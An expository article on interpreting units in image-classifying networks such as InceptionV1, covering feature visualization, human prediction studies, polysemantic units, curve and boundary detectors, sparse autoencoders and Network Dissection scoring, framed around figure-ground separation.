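A unit has a response at every position, so the researcher also has to decide how to score its response to a whole image. Zeiler and Fergus looked for the strongest single activations. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, averaged over all positions, which can change the ranking. For example, a chain-link fence that fills the frame and gives a moderate response everywhere may have a higher average than a lone dog on a lawn that gives a very high response at one position. For a unit that responds to outlines, averaging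 would presumably favour crowded scenes over a single object on a plain background, and could make the unit look like a texture detector.

Photographs show how a unit behaves under normal conditions, because the network learned from photographs. But features in photographs often occur together. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear with dogs' faces, so the best patches for an eye unit and a face unit may look much the same. Outlines also combine features. Colour, texture and sharpness often all change at the edge of an animal, so a unit that responds to any one of these changes could produce the same nine patches of animals' backs against blurred grass.

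### Synthesising an image

Feature visualization is supposed to get round this, because nothing enters the picture unless it raises the response. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, credit Erhan and colleagues with the first version. The procedure starts from random noise. At each step it calculates the gradient of the activation and moves all the pixels a little way in the direction that raises it. This is gradient ascent. Written out, the aim is to find the image x that maximises

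a(x) − λR(x)

and each step replaces x with

x + η · (∇a(x) − λ∇R(x))

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty on images with an unwanted property, λ is the weight of the penalty, η is the step size, and ∇ is the gradient. Without the penalty, each step adds a small multiple of the unit's exact filter to the image, and the filter must then be recalculated for the altered image.

For example, the six-pixel strip (1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2) produces an activation of 0.5 in the second-layer unit that responds to a rise in brightness followed by a fall. The unit's exact filter for this strip is (0, −1, 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5), and brightness can range from 0 to 5. Adding the whole filter to the strip once gives (1, 0, 4, 4, 0.5, 1.5) and raises the activation to 4. Three more steps, with any value that leaves the range moved back to the nearest limit, give (1, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0) and an activation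 of 7, the highest this unit can reach.

The result is a white bar with black on both sides. Pixel 1 still has its original brightness because the unit takes no input from it. Random noise works as a starting point, but an even grey strip would not, because every first-layer unit would be inactive and the gradient would be zero.

In a real network, ascent without a penalty tends to produce images full of fine, noise-like patterns that excite the unit strongly but mean nothing to a viewer. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which is any method of steering the process towards a preferred kind of image. They may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift or rotate the image slightly between steps, so that a pattern builds up only if it still excites the unit after small movements. A unit's activation may also have several separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs only one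 of them, so some versions generate a batch of images for the same unit and reward differences between the images.

Regularisation can add an even ground to the image. Suppose the penalty for the same strip is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, with λ = 0.25. A step in brightness of height d, in either of the two places where the unit responds to it, then adds d to the activation and 0.25d² to the weighted penalty, so the best height is 2. Steps anywhere else increase the penalty without raising the activation, so the best strip is an even ground with a slightly brighter bar, such as (1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 1). Pixel 1 now matches its neighbour solely because of the penalty, since the unit has no connection to pixel 1.

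When a feature visualization shows a clean shape on a plain background, the background may therefore have little to do with the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues warn in general terms that regularisation may affect how faithfully the images show what causes a response. The settings are also partly a matter of taste. According to Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, researchers refined the method to get the best-looking pictures and chose most of the settings for a single network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

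### What the highest responses leave out

Finding the photographs that excite a unit most and synthesising an image to excite it both describe the very top of the unit's range. The top nine photographs are fewer than one in 100,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million, and a synthesised image usually excites the unit more than any photograph does. But most of what later layers receive from the unit comes from weaker activations.

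A unit's top images can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. The strip unit's top images show bright bars, but the unit also responds to strong edges. The strip (1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5), which has one strong edge and no bar, gives an activation of 1, twice that of the faint bar in (1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2). In a collection of strips with many strong edges and few strong bars, most of the unit's responses would be to edges. Similarly, a middle-layer unit whose top patches all show complete outlines of animals could respond mostly to creases, shadows and fence posts across a whole collection of images. That would support claim 1 (local contrast) but not claim 2 (a preference for the outlines of objects).

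Another problem with synthesised images is that they need not resemble anything in a photograph. According to Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and may mislead. Someone could cause this by taking a unit that responds to bars and adding a much stronger response to a fine chequerboard that never occurs in photographs. The unit's response to every photograph stays the same, so a dataset search still returns bars. But gradient ascent may now climb towards the chequerboard, and anyone who relies on the synthesised image will describe the unit wrongly. The same thing could happen by accident, since training doesn't directly constrain how a unit responds to images unlike those in the training set.

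### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If these pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square painted over in its average colour. In one copy they put the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

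All participants except a control group saw nine reference images that strongly activated the same unit, to help them with the task. Depending on the group, these were synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Each group, including the control, had 50 crowd workers, who each answered 18 main trials. The two lead authors also took the test as experts.

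| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |

(The abstract gives 68% for synthesised images.) Among the crowd workers, only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. So the reference images helped a little, but synthesised ones had no advantage over photographs. People who saw synthesised images also agreed with each other less, scoring 0.14 against 0.33 for people who saw photographs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

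The control group's 60% needs explaining too, since these people had no information about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that use only the two altered copies. Always choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the patch with less pixel variation. Choosing the copy with the square further from the centre did no better than chance.

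The object rule bears on the figure-ground question. Three of the authors applied it by hand, and in 58 of the 180 trials they had very little confidence in their choice, for instance when the photograph had no main object. They replaced those choices with coin flips. Since a coin flip is right half the time, the rule must have been right in about 69% of the other 122 trials. In photographs that excite a unit, the region that affects the unit most is therefore usually on the object, as one would expect if units respond more to figures than to grounds. But the variation rule, which ignores objects, did just as well overall. A patch of sky or lawn tends to have less contrast than a dog, so units that respond only to local contrast could produce the same scores.

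This experiment may understate the value of feature visualization. A 90-pixel square covers 16% of an image 224 pixels wide. If synthesised images help people tell whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or a dog's face, a test with a square large enough to hide both is unlikely to reveal that advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the square limit the test's precision. Performance also varied widely between units. People were near chance or slightly above it on most units, but did well on one in the eighth of the nine layers tested that apparently responded to yellow and black.

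An earlier experiment by the same group had used an easier task, in which people chose between two different photographs instead of two altered copies of one. Photographs helped them more than synthesised images did. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended that task to nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some had been trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first set. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

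With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for all the networks. No network was easier than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. There had been some reason to expect better results from the larger networks, because a network with more units can have a separate unit for each feature, which should make the units easier to describe. People again scored higher with photographs than with synthesised images in every network for which both were available.

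However, the 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other among the least. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel report that scores drop dramatically when they make the task harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations. This is fairly direct evidence that people who learn about a unit from its top images learn little about its ordinary responses.

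A high score doesn't show that a unit responds to one thing either. If four of the nine references show cats and five show cars, a participant will correctly choose a new photograph of a cat over one of a lamp post, without any idea why cats and cars belong together.

### The unit for cats and cars

InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call it 4e:55 because it is number 55 in layer 4e, the seventh of the network's nine main blocks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that networks consist of understandable features, and that even units that are mysterious at first usually have a simple explanation. They made an exception for units that respond to several unrelated things, which they called polysemantic neurons, and 4e:55 became the standard example. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*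 quotes the original description, in which the unit responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

The leading explanation for polysemantic units was superposition. If a layer has to represent more features than it has units, it can represent each feature as a combination of units, so each unit takes part in several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is a property of a unit, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The hypothesis implied that the top images of a single unit would often be a meaningless mixture, so many researchers moved on to methods such as sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used these to split some of the network's polysemantic units into simpler features.

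On 15 October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the original interpretation, which he had helped develop. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes reopening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking for a few seconds what one thing the unit might respond to. His answer was a V shape, which fits both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car photographed at an angle.

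Other cases fit this description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. Round shapes inhibit the unit. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says that a snail's shell and a dobermann's face don't excite it. These negative cases are useful because a collection of top images doesn't include them. If the unit responded to the faces of pets, the dobermann should have excited it. Cat legs fit the description less clearly, since a single leg is not obviously V-shaped, though a pair might be.

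Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, it now says that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This is a weaker claim than that the unit detects Vs. A V detector should respond strongly to a bare V on a blank ground, but not to a cat's face with its pointed outline hidden. If the unit instead detects cats and cars that happen to share a V, the bare V might excite it only weakly, and the cat's eyes and fur might still excite it strongly. More photographs of cats won't distinguish these possibilities, because the V, the eyes and the fur nearly always appear together.

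Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, was unconvinced by the essay's larger argument. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The complaint about looseness is serious. With enough effort, a person can find something in common between almost any two objects, and a label thought of after seeing the images will naturally fit them, so it has to predict new ones as well. The pool table and the bullet train are good evidence if Cammarata used the V label to find them, and weaker evidence if they were among the images that suggested it.

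Cammarata gives a partial answer in another passage that thezvi quotes, where he proposes regarding a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron whose meanings are grouped because the network treats them as similar. On this view, a unit can respond to several kinds of object, but the grouping is not arbitrary. The revision of 30 October also moves toward it. For 4e:55, at least, the remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about whether cats and cars that share a V count as one meaning or two.

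Nanda has another objection that a better label would not remove. He argues that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, as Hindustan Times reports, and that a full understanding has to include how neurons work in combination. A list of top images is incomplete in just this way, however good the label. (Most of the later work concerns language models, where Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.)

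Cammarata reports more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the original's last layer, but he judged 99 to 100% of the units in the new version's last layer easily interpretable. The result held for versions that differed 300-fold in size. Smaller versions had coarser units, such as a single unit for cars in general where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

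The two studies measured different things, so this result may not conflict with the finding that newer architectures are no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The crowd workers had never seen a unit's connections and had to match pictures quickly, while Cammarata had spent years on this network and could examine each unit with better tools. His modified InceptionV1 is also a different network from ConvNeXt. Still, the figure of 99 to 100% is based on a researcher's judgement that a unit makes sense, and the crowd experiments show that someone who makes that judgement may still predict the unit's responses poorly.

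### Naming shapes after objects

Even under the weaker reading, 4e:55 is a good reason to be wary of the names people give to middle-layer units. Cammarata writes, in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that he used to think of neurons as "human-shaped nouns". This habit is easy to fall into with ImageNet, where every photograph is labeled with a noun. Someone who sees a grid of cats and cars will write down "cats and cars", which makes the unit look like an arbitrary mixture. To avoid this, Cammarata asks how one would describe the unit without using groups of nouns.

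The network has to distinguish cats from cars by the time it produces class scores, but it doesn't have to do so in a middle layer such as 4e. A shape that occurs in both is useful for recognising either, and later layers can combine it with fur or headlights. A unit that looks like a poor object detector may therefore be reliably detecting something simpler. Conversely, a person who expects simple shapes may call a unit a V detector when it responds only if the V is surrounded by the texture of fur or metal.

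If the V label is right, the unit fits better with the idea that middle layers respond to outlines, since a cat's face and a bullet train share mainly the shape of their contour. But the cases reported so far are all pointed objects against a background. A V-shaped patch of sky between two round treetops has a similar contour, but the objects are outside the V. If that excites 4e:55 as much as a cat's face does, the unit responds to the shape of the contour and carries little information about which side the object is on.

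## Reading the weights between layers

Top photographs and synthesised images show what activates a unit, but the weights show how the network computes that response. If a unit's largest positive weights are on vertical-line units at positions stacked one above another, it probably responds to long vertical lines, whatever objects appear in its top photographs. Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, point out that researchers had rarely looked at weights beyond the first layer. Their article belongs to Circuits, a series that Chris Olah and others at OpenAI began publishing in the online journal Distill in 2020. Nearly all of the series concerns InceptionV1.

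Weights help answer the figure-ground question because each one applies at a particular position. A unit that signals which side of an edge is the object has to treat its left and right differently, and that difference should appear in its own weights or in those of the units below it.

### What a weight between two units means

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, proposes understanding the units correctly first, then the weights that connect them. Both steps are difficult. A large weight can't be interpreted if we don't know what the unit it connects to represents, and mislabeling an early unit introduces an error into every description that relies on it.

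A unit in a later layer computes the same kind of sum as one in the first, with the responses of earlier units in place of pixels:

v = b + Σ w_c(p) · a_c(p), over all units c in the layer below and all positions p in the window

Here a_c(p) is the response of unit c at position p, and w_c(p) is the weight on that response. Responses are never negative after a ReLU, so a positive weight always excites and a negative weight always inhibits. The weights from each earlier unit form a small grid, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, that shows where its response excites the later unit and where it inhibits it.

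For example, suppose one earlier unit responds to fine detail and another to smooth areas, and a later unit has these weights on them:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the fine-detail unit | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weight on the smooth-area unit | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If each earlier unit outputs 1 where its pattern is present, an image that is detailed on the left and smooth on the right gives a sum of 2. The mirror image gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Fine detail everywhere gives 1 − 1 = 0. This unit therefore responds to a change in detail, and only in one direction.

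Real units have far more inputs. A mixed3b unit with a 5 by 5 window has 6,400 weights on the 256 units of mixed3a, so researchers mostly look at the largest ones. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knows how much the many small ones matter.

Before many of its larger filters, InceptionV1 compresses the layer below into a small number of channels, which are often hard to interpret. The Circuits researchers skip this bottleneck by multiplying the weights on either side of it, and they call the products expanded weights. The multiplication ignores the ReLU in between. This is usually harmless, but it gives a badly wrong answer for boundary units.

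### A catalogue of 1,056 units

In 2020 Olah's group sorted all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five convolutional layers into families, such as a dozen units that respond to the same feature in different orientations. They used feature visualizations, photographs and the weights into and out of each unit. They spent months on some units and a few minutes on others. They suspect some families are real, but describe many as categories of convenience.

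The layers run as follows:

- conv2d0 has 64 units. Most are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one orientation, or colour-contrast units, which respond to one colour beside a nearly opposite one.
- conv2d1 has another 64. Its complex Gabor units respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and tolerate small shifts in its position. They do this by adding up Gabor filters that are negatives of each other.
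- conv2d2 has 192 units, including the first line detectors, tiny curves and corners, and many textures. Colour centre-surround units respond to one colour in the middle and another around it. A handful of units respond to different textures on their two sides.
- mixed3a has 256 units and much more variety, with larger curves, small circles, triangles and transitions from fine to coarse detail.
- mixed3b has 480 units. It has boundary detectors, more complex curved shapes, parted fur and crude heads, alongside simple colour units and many units that nobody could describe neatly.

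Some families have a published count or share. The newsletter Dynamically Typed gives the figure for the first layer in *Distill*, its summary of the catalogue, and *Branch Specialization* (2021) gives the counts for black-and-white and curve-related units.

| Layer | Family | Units | Share of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters and colour contrast | about 54 | 85% |
| conv2d2 | Lines | about 48 | 25% |
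| mixed3a | Fine detail beside smooth areas | 15 | 5.9% |
| mixed3a | Black and white versus colour | 9 | 3.5% |
| mixed3b | All curve-related shapes | 30 | 6.3% |
| mixed3b | Curve detectors proper | 10 | 2.1% |

The black-and-white units show why inhibition matters. Almost all the large weights of one such unit are negative and connect it to colour units, so it responds when none of those colours is present. A deconvnet picture drops negative signals, so it would show almost none of this inhibition.

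*Branch Specialization* also gives a reason to think that some families are more than convenient labels. InceptionV1 has separate branches for filters of different sizes, and all 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are in the 5 by 5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. The probability of this by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The same branch has more than its share of boundary detectors, many of which take input from the same earlier units as the curves. Filter size alone doesn't seem to explain the grouping, since the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3a specialises in colour and has no curves.

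### Fine detail on one side

Fifteen units in mixed3a, called high-low frequency detectors, respond to fine detail beside a smooth area. (Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image.) The Circuits researchers had not expected to find these detectors. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues test this description of the units in three ways before examining the weights.

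First, they synthesised batches of images for each unit and rewarded differences within the batch. Every image still had fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Next, they collected the photographs that activated the units most strongly. Many showed a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. Finally, they drew artificial patterns with a fine texture on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio between the two textures' frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all angles.

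The weights explain the direction. Schubert and colleagues found that the strongest weights of all these detectors fall on the same two groups of conv2d2 units. They confirmed this with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few patterns:

w_c(p) ≈ u_c · s(p) + u′_c · s′(p)

Here u_c and u′_c measure how strongly unit c belongs to each group, and can't be negative. The patterns s(p) and s′(p) give each group's effect at each position, and can have either sign. One group responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The two position patterns were nearly opposite in sign, so where fine detail excites the detector, coarse detail inhibits it. This closely resembles the three-position example above.

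These detectors' sensitivity to direction seems to arise in mixed3a, from earlier units that mostly lack it. The network could instead have taken earlier units that already respond to a contrast between two textures and lined them up along the edge. One conv2d2 unit, number 181, does respond to texture contrast, but the detector it feeds into uses it as another source of fine detail.

These tests strongly support claim 1 (local contrast) and count against claim 2 (a preference for the outlines of objects). Schubert and colleagues say that high-low frequency detectors are not the same as boundary detectors, because they also respond where there is no object boundary. *Zoom In* describes them more cautiously as one of several heuristics for finding boundaries, especially when the background is out of focus.

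Claim 3 is that the units signal which side is the object. Each unit does have a preferred side, but it is the detailed side, which is the object only if the photographer focused on it and it has some texture. When a blurred leaf covers the left of a sharp brick wall, the unit for detail on the right responds, even though the object is on the left.

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always 29 to 33% of the way through the network and again with a fine and a coarse component. They also found candidates in an AlexNet trained to classify places instead of objects, a task for which picking out a foreground object is presumably less useful. Entezari and Bair separately found AlexNet units that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

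Brains may use a related cue. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes a study by Ding and colleagues of two-part neurons in the mouse visual cortex. These neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, while the classic cells respond to edges in brightness. Andreas Tolias of Stanford University, one of the researchers, says that separating an object from its background requires this kind of signal. Even if he is right, a mouse neuron that relied on this signal alone would have the same trouble with the leaf and the wall.

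### How boundary units lose the side

Vision researchers distinguish an edge, which is an abrupt change in brightness or colour, from a boundary, where one object or surface ends and another begins. The boundary detectors in mixed3b come closer to detecting boundaries in this sense than any units in earlier layers. Unit 345, for example, responds to vertical boundaries. It has positive weights, arranged along a vertical line, from edge units, colour-contrast units, high-low frequency detectors and units that respond where a line ends.

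Adding up cues helps because false boundaries usually have fewer of them than real ones. The edge of a shadow changes the brightness but hardly affects the texture, and a printed stripe changes the colour but not the focus. Suppose each of three cues adds 1 to the sum and the bias is −1.5. A shadow with one cue then produces no response, a stripe with two produces 0.5, and the outline of a dog with all three produces 1.5. In principle, a unit like this supports claim 2, but the weights don't show how well the real units reject shadows and stripes in photographs.

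Boundary detection also seems to be the main use of the high-low frequency detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b units by the total strength of their weights on these detectors, and eight of the top 20 helped detect some kind of boundary. Some of the weights are negative, which lowers the later unit's response where the detail changes, so the unit responds more strongly to unbroken regions. This helps group the parts of a surface, a different aspect of figure-ground separation from finding the surface's border.

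The weights also show why boundary units respond alike to both directions of change. Unit 345 has similar positive weights on the detectors for detail on the left and the detectors for detail on the right. To see the effect, let d be the sum in the three-position example, so that d is 2 when the detail is on the left and −2 when it is on the right. One high-low frequency detector returns max(0, d) and its mirror image returns max(0, −d). A boundary unit that adds them computes

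max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|

The result is 2 either way. The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 use the same method to respond equally whichever side of an edge is dark. This makes them good boundary detectors, because dogs can be darker or lighter than the lawn and can stand on either side of the frame, but it removes the information that claim 3 requires.

The example also shows how expanded weights can mislead. If a researcher multiplies the weights through both layers and ignores the ReLUs, the two detectors contribute d and −d, which sum to zero. According to *Visualizing Weights*, this happens with unit 345. Fine detail two layers down can excite or inhibit the unit depending on the surroundings, but the expanded weights show no effect. The article suggests examining the gradient for particular images instead, or finding the largest effect that one unit can have on the other.

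Line endings, one of unit 345's inputs, could still indicate which side of a contour is in front. A line that stops at a contour often belongs to the surface behind, as when a fence rail disappears behind a cow. If the unit weighted line endings on its left differently from those on its right, its response could depend on which surface is in front. That would be surprising, though, because its response depends little on the direction of changes in colour and detail.

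Boundary units also have limited context. Along the widest path through InceptionV1, the receptive field is 59 pixels wide in mixed3a and 91 in mixed3b. A boundary unit can therefore draw on at most a sixth of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image. This may include the whole outline of a distant bird, but only a short stretch of the outline of a dog that fills the frame.

The layer as a whole may still encode which side the detail is on. Other units in mixed3b respond to particular textures at particular places, and the next layer, mixed4a, has at least four high-low frequency detectors of its own, on a larger scale. That information must therefore get through mixed3b somehow, and a unit in a later layer could combine it with the output of a boundary unit.

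### Testing the curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are the most thoroughly studied units in the network. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that they detect curves: synthesised images, photographs, drawn curves, rotated photographs, incoming weights, outgoing weights, and a hand-built copy of the detectors.

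Cammarata, who did much of this work, took photographs from across the whole range of responses of one unit, mixed3b 379, to avoid relying on the images that activate it most. Without seeing the activations, he sorted more than 800 of them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. Almost all of the strongest responses came from curves. Straight lines tended to leave the unit's weighted sum of inputs near zero, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation made the sum most negative.

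The unit is active at only about 11% of positions, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that excite it weakly. When he weighted the responses by strength and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output. He thinks part of the remainder came from faint curves he had missed, because tracing the responses back to the layer below often revealed one. This explanation is reasonable, but it uses the unit's response to correct the labels that were supposed to test it.

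Drawn curves avoid the problem, since the person drawing them knows what is there. Cammarata and his colleagues varied the curves' orientation and radius, and found drawings that raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The units responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations. Sharp corners activated them less than curves did, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. However, some barely visible changes to a drawing shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are more fragile than the name "curve detector" suggests.

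The circuit is fairly simple: Gabor filters feed line units, lines feed small early curves, and the mixed3b units have positive weights on lines and early curves at each point along the arc. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues built an artificial version by setting all of its weights, about 50,000, by hand. Its responses to drawn curves resembled those of the trained units across a range of radii and orientations. Rebuilding a unit from its description clearly takes a good deal of understanding, and researchers have done it for few other units in any image classifier.

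The curve detectors give mixed evidence on whether the network separates figure from ground. They respond strongly to a bare arc on a blank background, which is not the outline of any object, so they don't satisfy claim 2. But the ones in mixed3b distinguish which way a curve bulges. An arc that bulges upwards excites different units from one that bulges downwards, whereas earlier curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to the opposite curve. Compact objects mostly bulge outwards, so the object is probably on the inner side of the curve. An archway is an exception, because the opening is on the inner side and the stone is outside. The units' responses depend little on colour or texture, so the top of a ball and the top of an archway can excite the same unit.

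Later layers use the curves to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Photographs showed that unit 406 in mixed4a, which at first looked like another curve detector with odd side effects, responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. By this stage the curve is part of an object, but a rim can have the same cup on both sides, in which case the edge does not separate the cup from its background.

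Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. These detectors may not require convolution, since Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, extracted about 6,600 features from vision transformers and found some specialised for curves.

### Features spread over several units

None of the ten curve detectors responds well to curves at certain orientations. Double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. They appear to be polysemantic, and in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* Liv Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to look for their underlying features.

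A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe the activity of a layer as a sum of a few features. If x is the list of all the units' responses at one position, it finds

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across the units, and each f is the strength of that feature in this image. There are more features than units, but most strengths should be zero, so training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths.

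If two units have responses of 0.6 and 0.8, the autoencoder could use one feature for each, with strengths that add up to 1.4. If this combination is common, it is more efficient to learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) as a single feature with a strength of 1. The autoencoder can therefore find a feature that no single unit represents.

Gorton trained autoencoders on 5 billion samples of activity from the same five layers Olah's group had catalogued. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered the 96 units of the 5 by 5 branch and had eight times as many features. Some features matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to drawn curves at orientations those detectors missed. A catalogue of single units can therefore be incomplete even for curve detectors, the family researchers know best.

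The autoencoder split the double curve detector mixed3b 359 mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. A penalty that rewards short descriptions will favour separate curves whether or not the later layers treat them separately.

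Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. According to a later appendix, many features are spread over several branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss some of them. Even the most concentrated feature in mixed3b had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. In *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a variant of the method to later layers, allowing only a fixed number of active features at a time. He found examples of features concentrated in particular branches in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e.

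Cammarata's October 2026 essay casts doubt on the need to split units into separate features. If the cats and cars that unit 4e:55 responds to belong together, the two curves that a double curve detector responds to may too, and splitting them could hide something that the network uses. Gorton's new curve features would still be hard to dismiss, because they respond at orientations that the known curve detectors don't cover.

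Of the units Gorton decomposed, the most relevant to figure and ground is mixed3b 376, a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. The fur-specific feature is the closest thing to a border-ownership signal in these five layers. ImageNet contains many dogs, and fur in its photographs nearly always belongs to the animal in front, so fur on the left of a boundary usually means that the object is on the left. The feature would indicate the wrong side if the fur were in the background, as with a pair of spectacles on a sheepskin rug.

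## Comparing activations with human-drawn masks

When researchers describe a unit as a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side, they rely on someone's judgment of the pictures. Comparing activations with human-drawn masks depends less on the judge. Once people have marked which pixels belong to a dog, a lawn or the sky, a program can measure how closely each unit's activation map matches the regions for each label. A mask of an object also records what people regard as the figure in a photograph, so masks are an obvious tool for testing whether a network separates figure from ground.

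Researchers have compared masks with single units, with weighted sums of units, and with the output of small models trained on a whole layer. The match improves as more units contribute, but it becomes less clear that the classifier itself uses the information.

### Scoring one unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit's activation map as a rough mask and compared it with existing labels. They first merged five collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They then took each unit through four steps:

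1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks, filling in values between the original positions, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T.
4. Compare the marked pixels M with the mask L for each label.

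The comparison uses intersection over union, added up over images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Suppose a dog covers 400 pixels of a small image and the unit is active on 300 pixels, of which 140 are on the dog. The union is 400 + 300 − 140 = 560 pixels, so the score is 140/560 = 0.25. The unit misses 65% of the dog, and more than half of its active pixels are off the dog. Yet this is a high score for a single unit. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, single out bus and aeroplane units in two deep networks as good detectors because they score above 0.25.

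A unit that responds only to outlines could get the same score. Suppose a dog fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels, and the unit is active in a band 4 pixels wide along the square's border, half inside and half outside. The band has 144 pixels inside the square and 176 outside, so the score is 144/(400 + 176) = 0.25. If the unit responded only to the outlines of dogs, Network Dissection would label it "dog".

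Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of its best-matching label if the score is above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient. In the example, 27 shared pixels would be enough, so 91% of the active pixels could be outside the dog. One reason to set the cutoff so low is that the threshold T limits how high a score can go. If sky fills 10% of the labelled area and the unit is active on 0.5% of the labelled area, the unit can score at most 0.05, even if every active pixel is in the sky.

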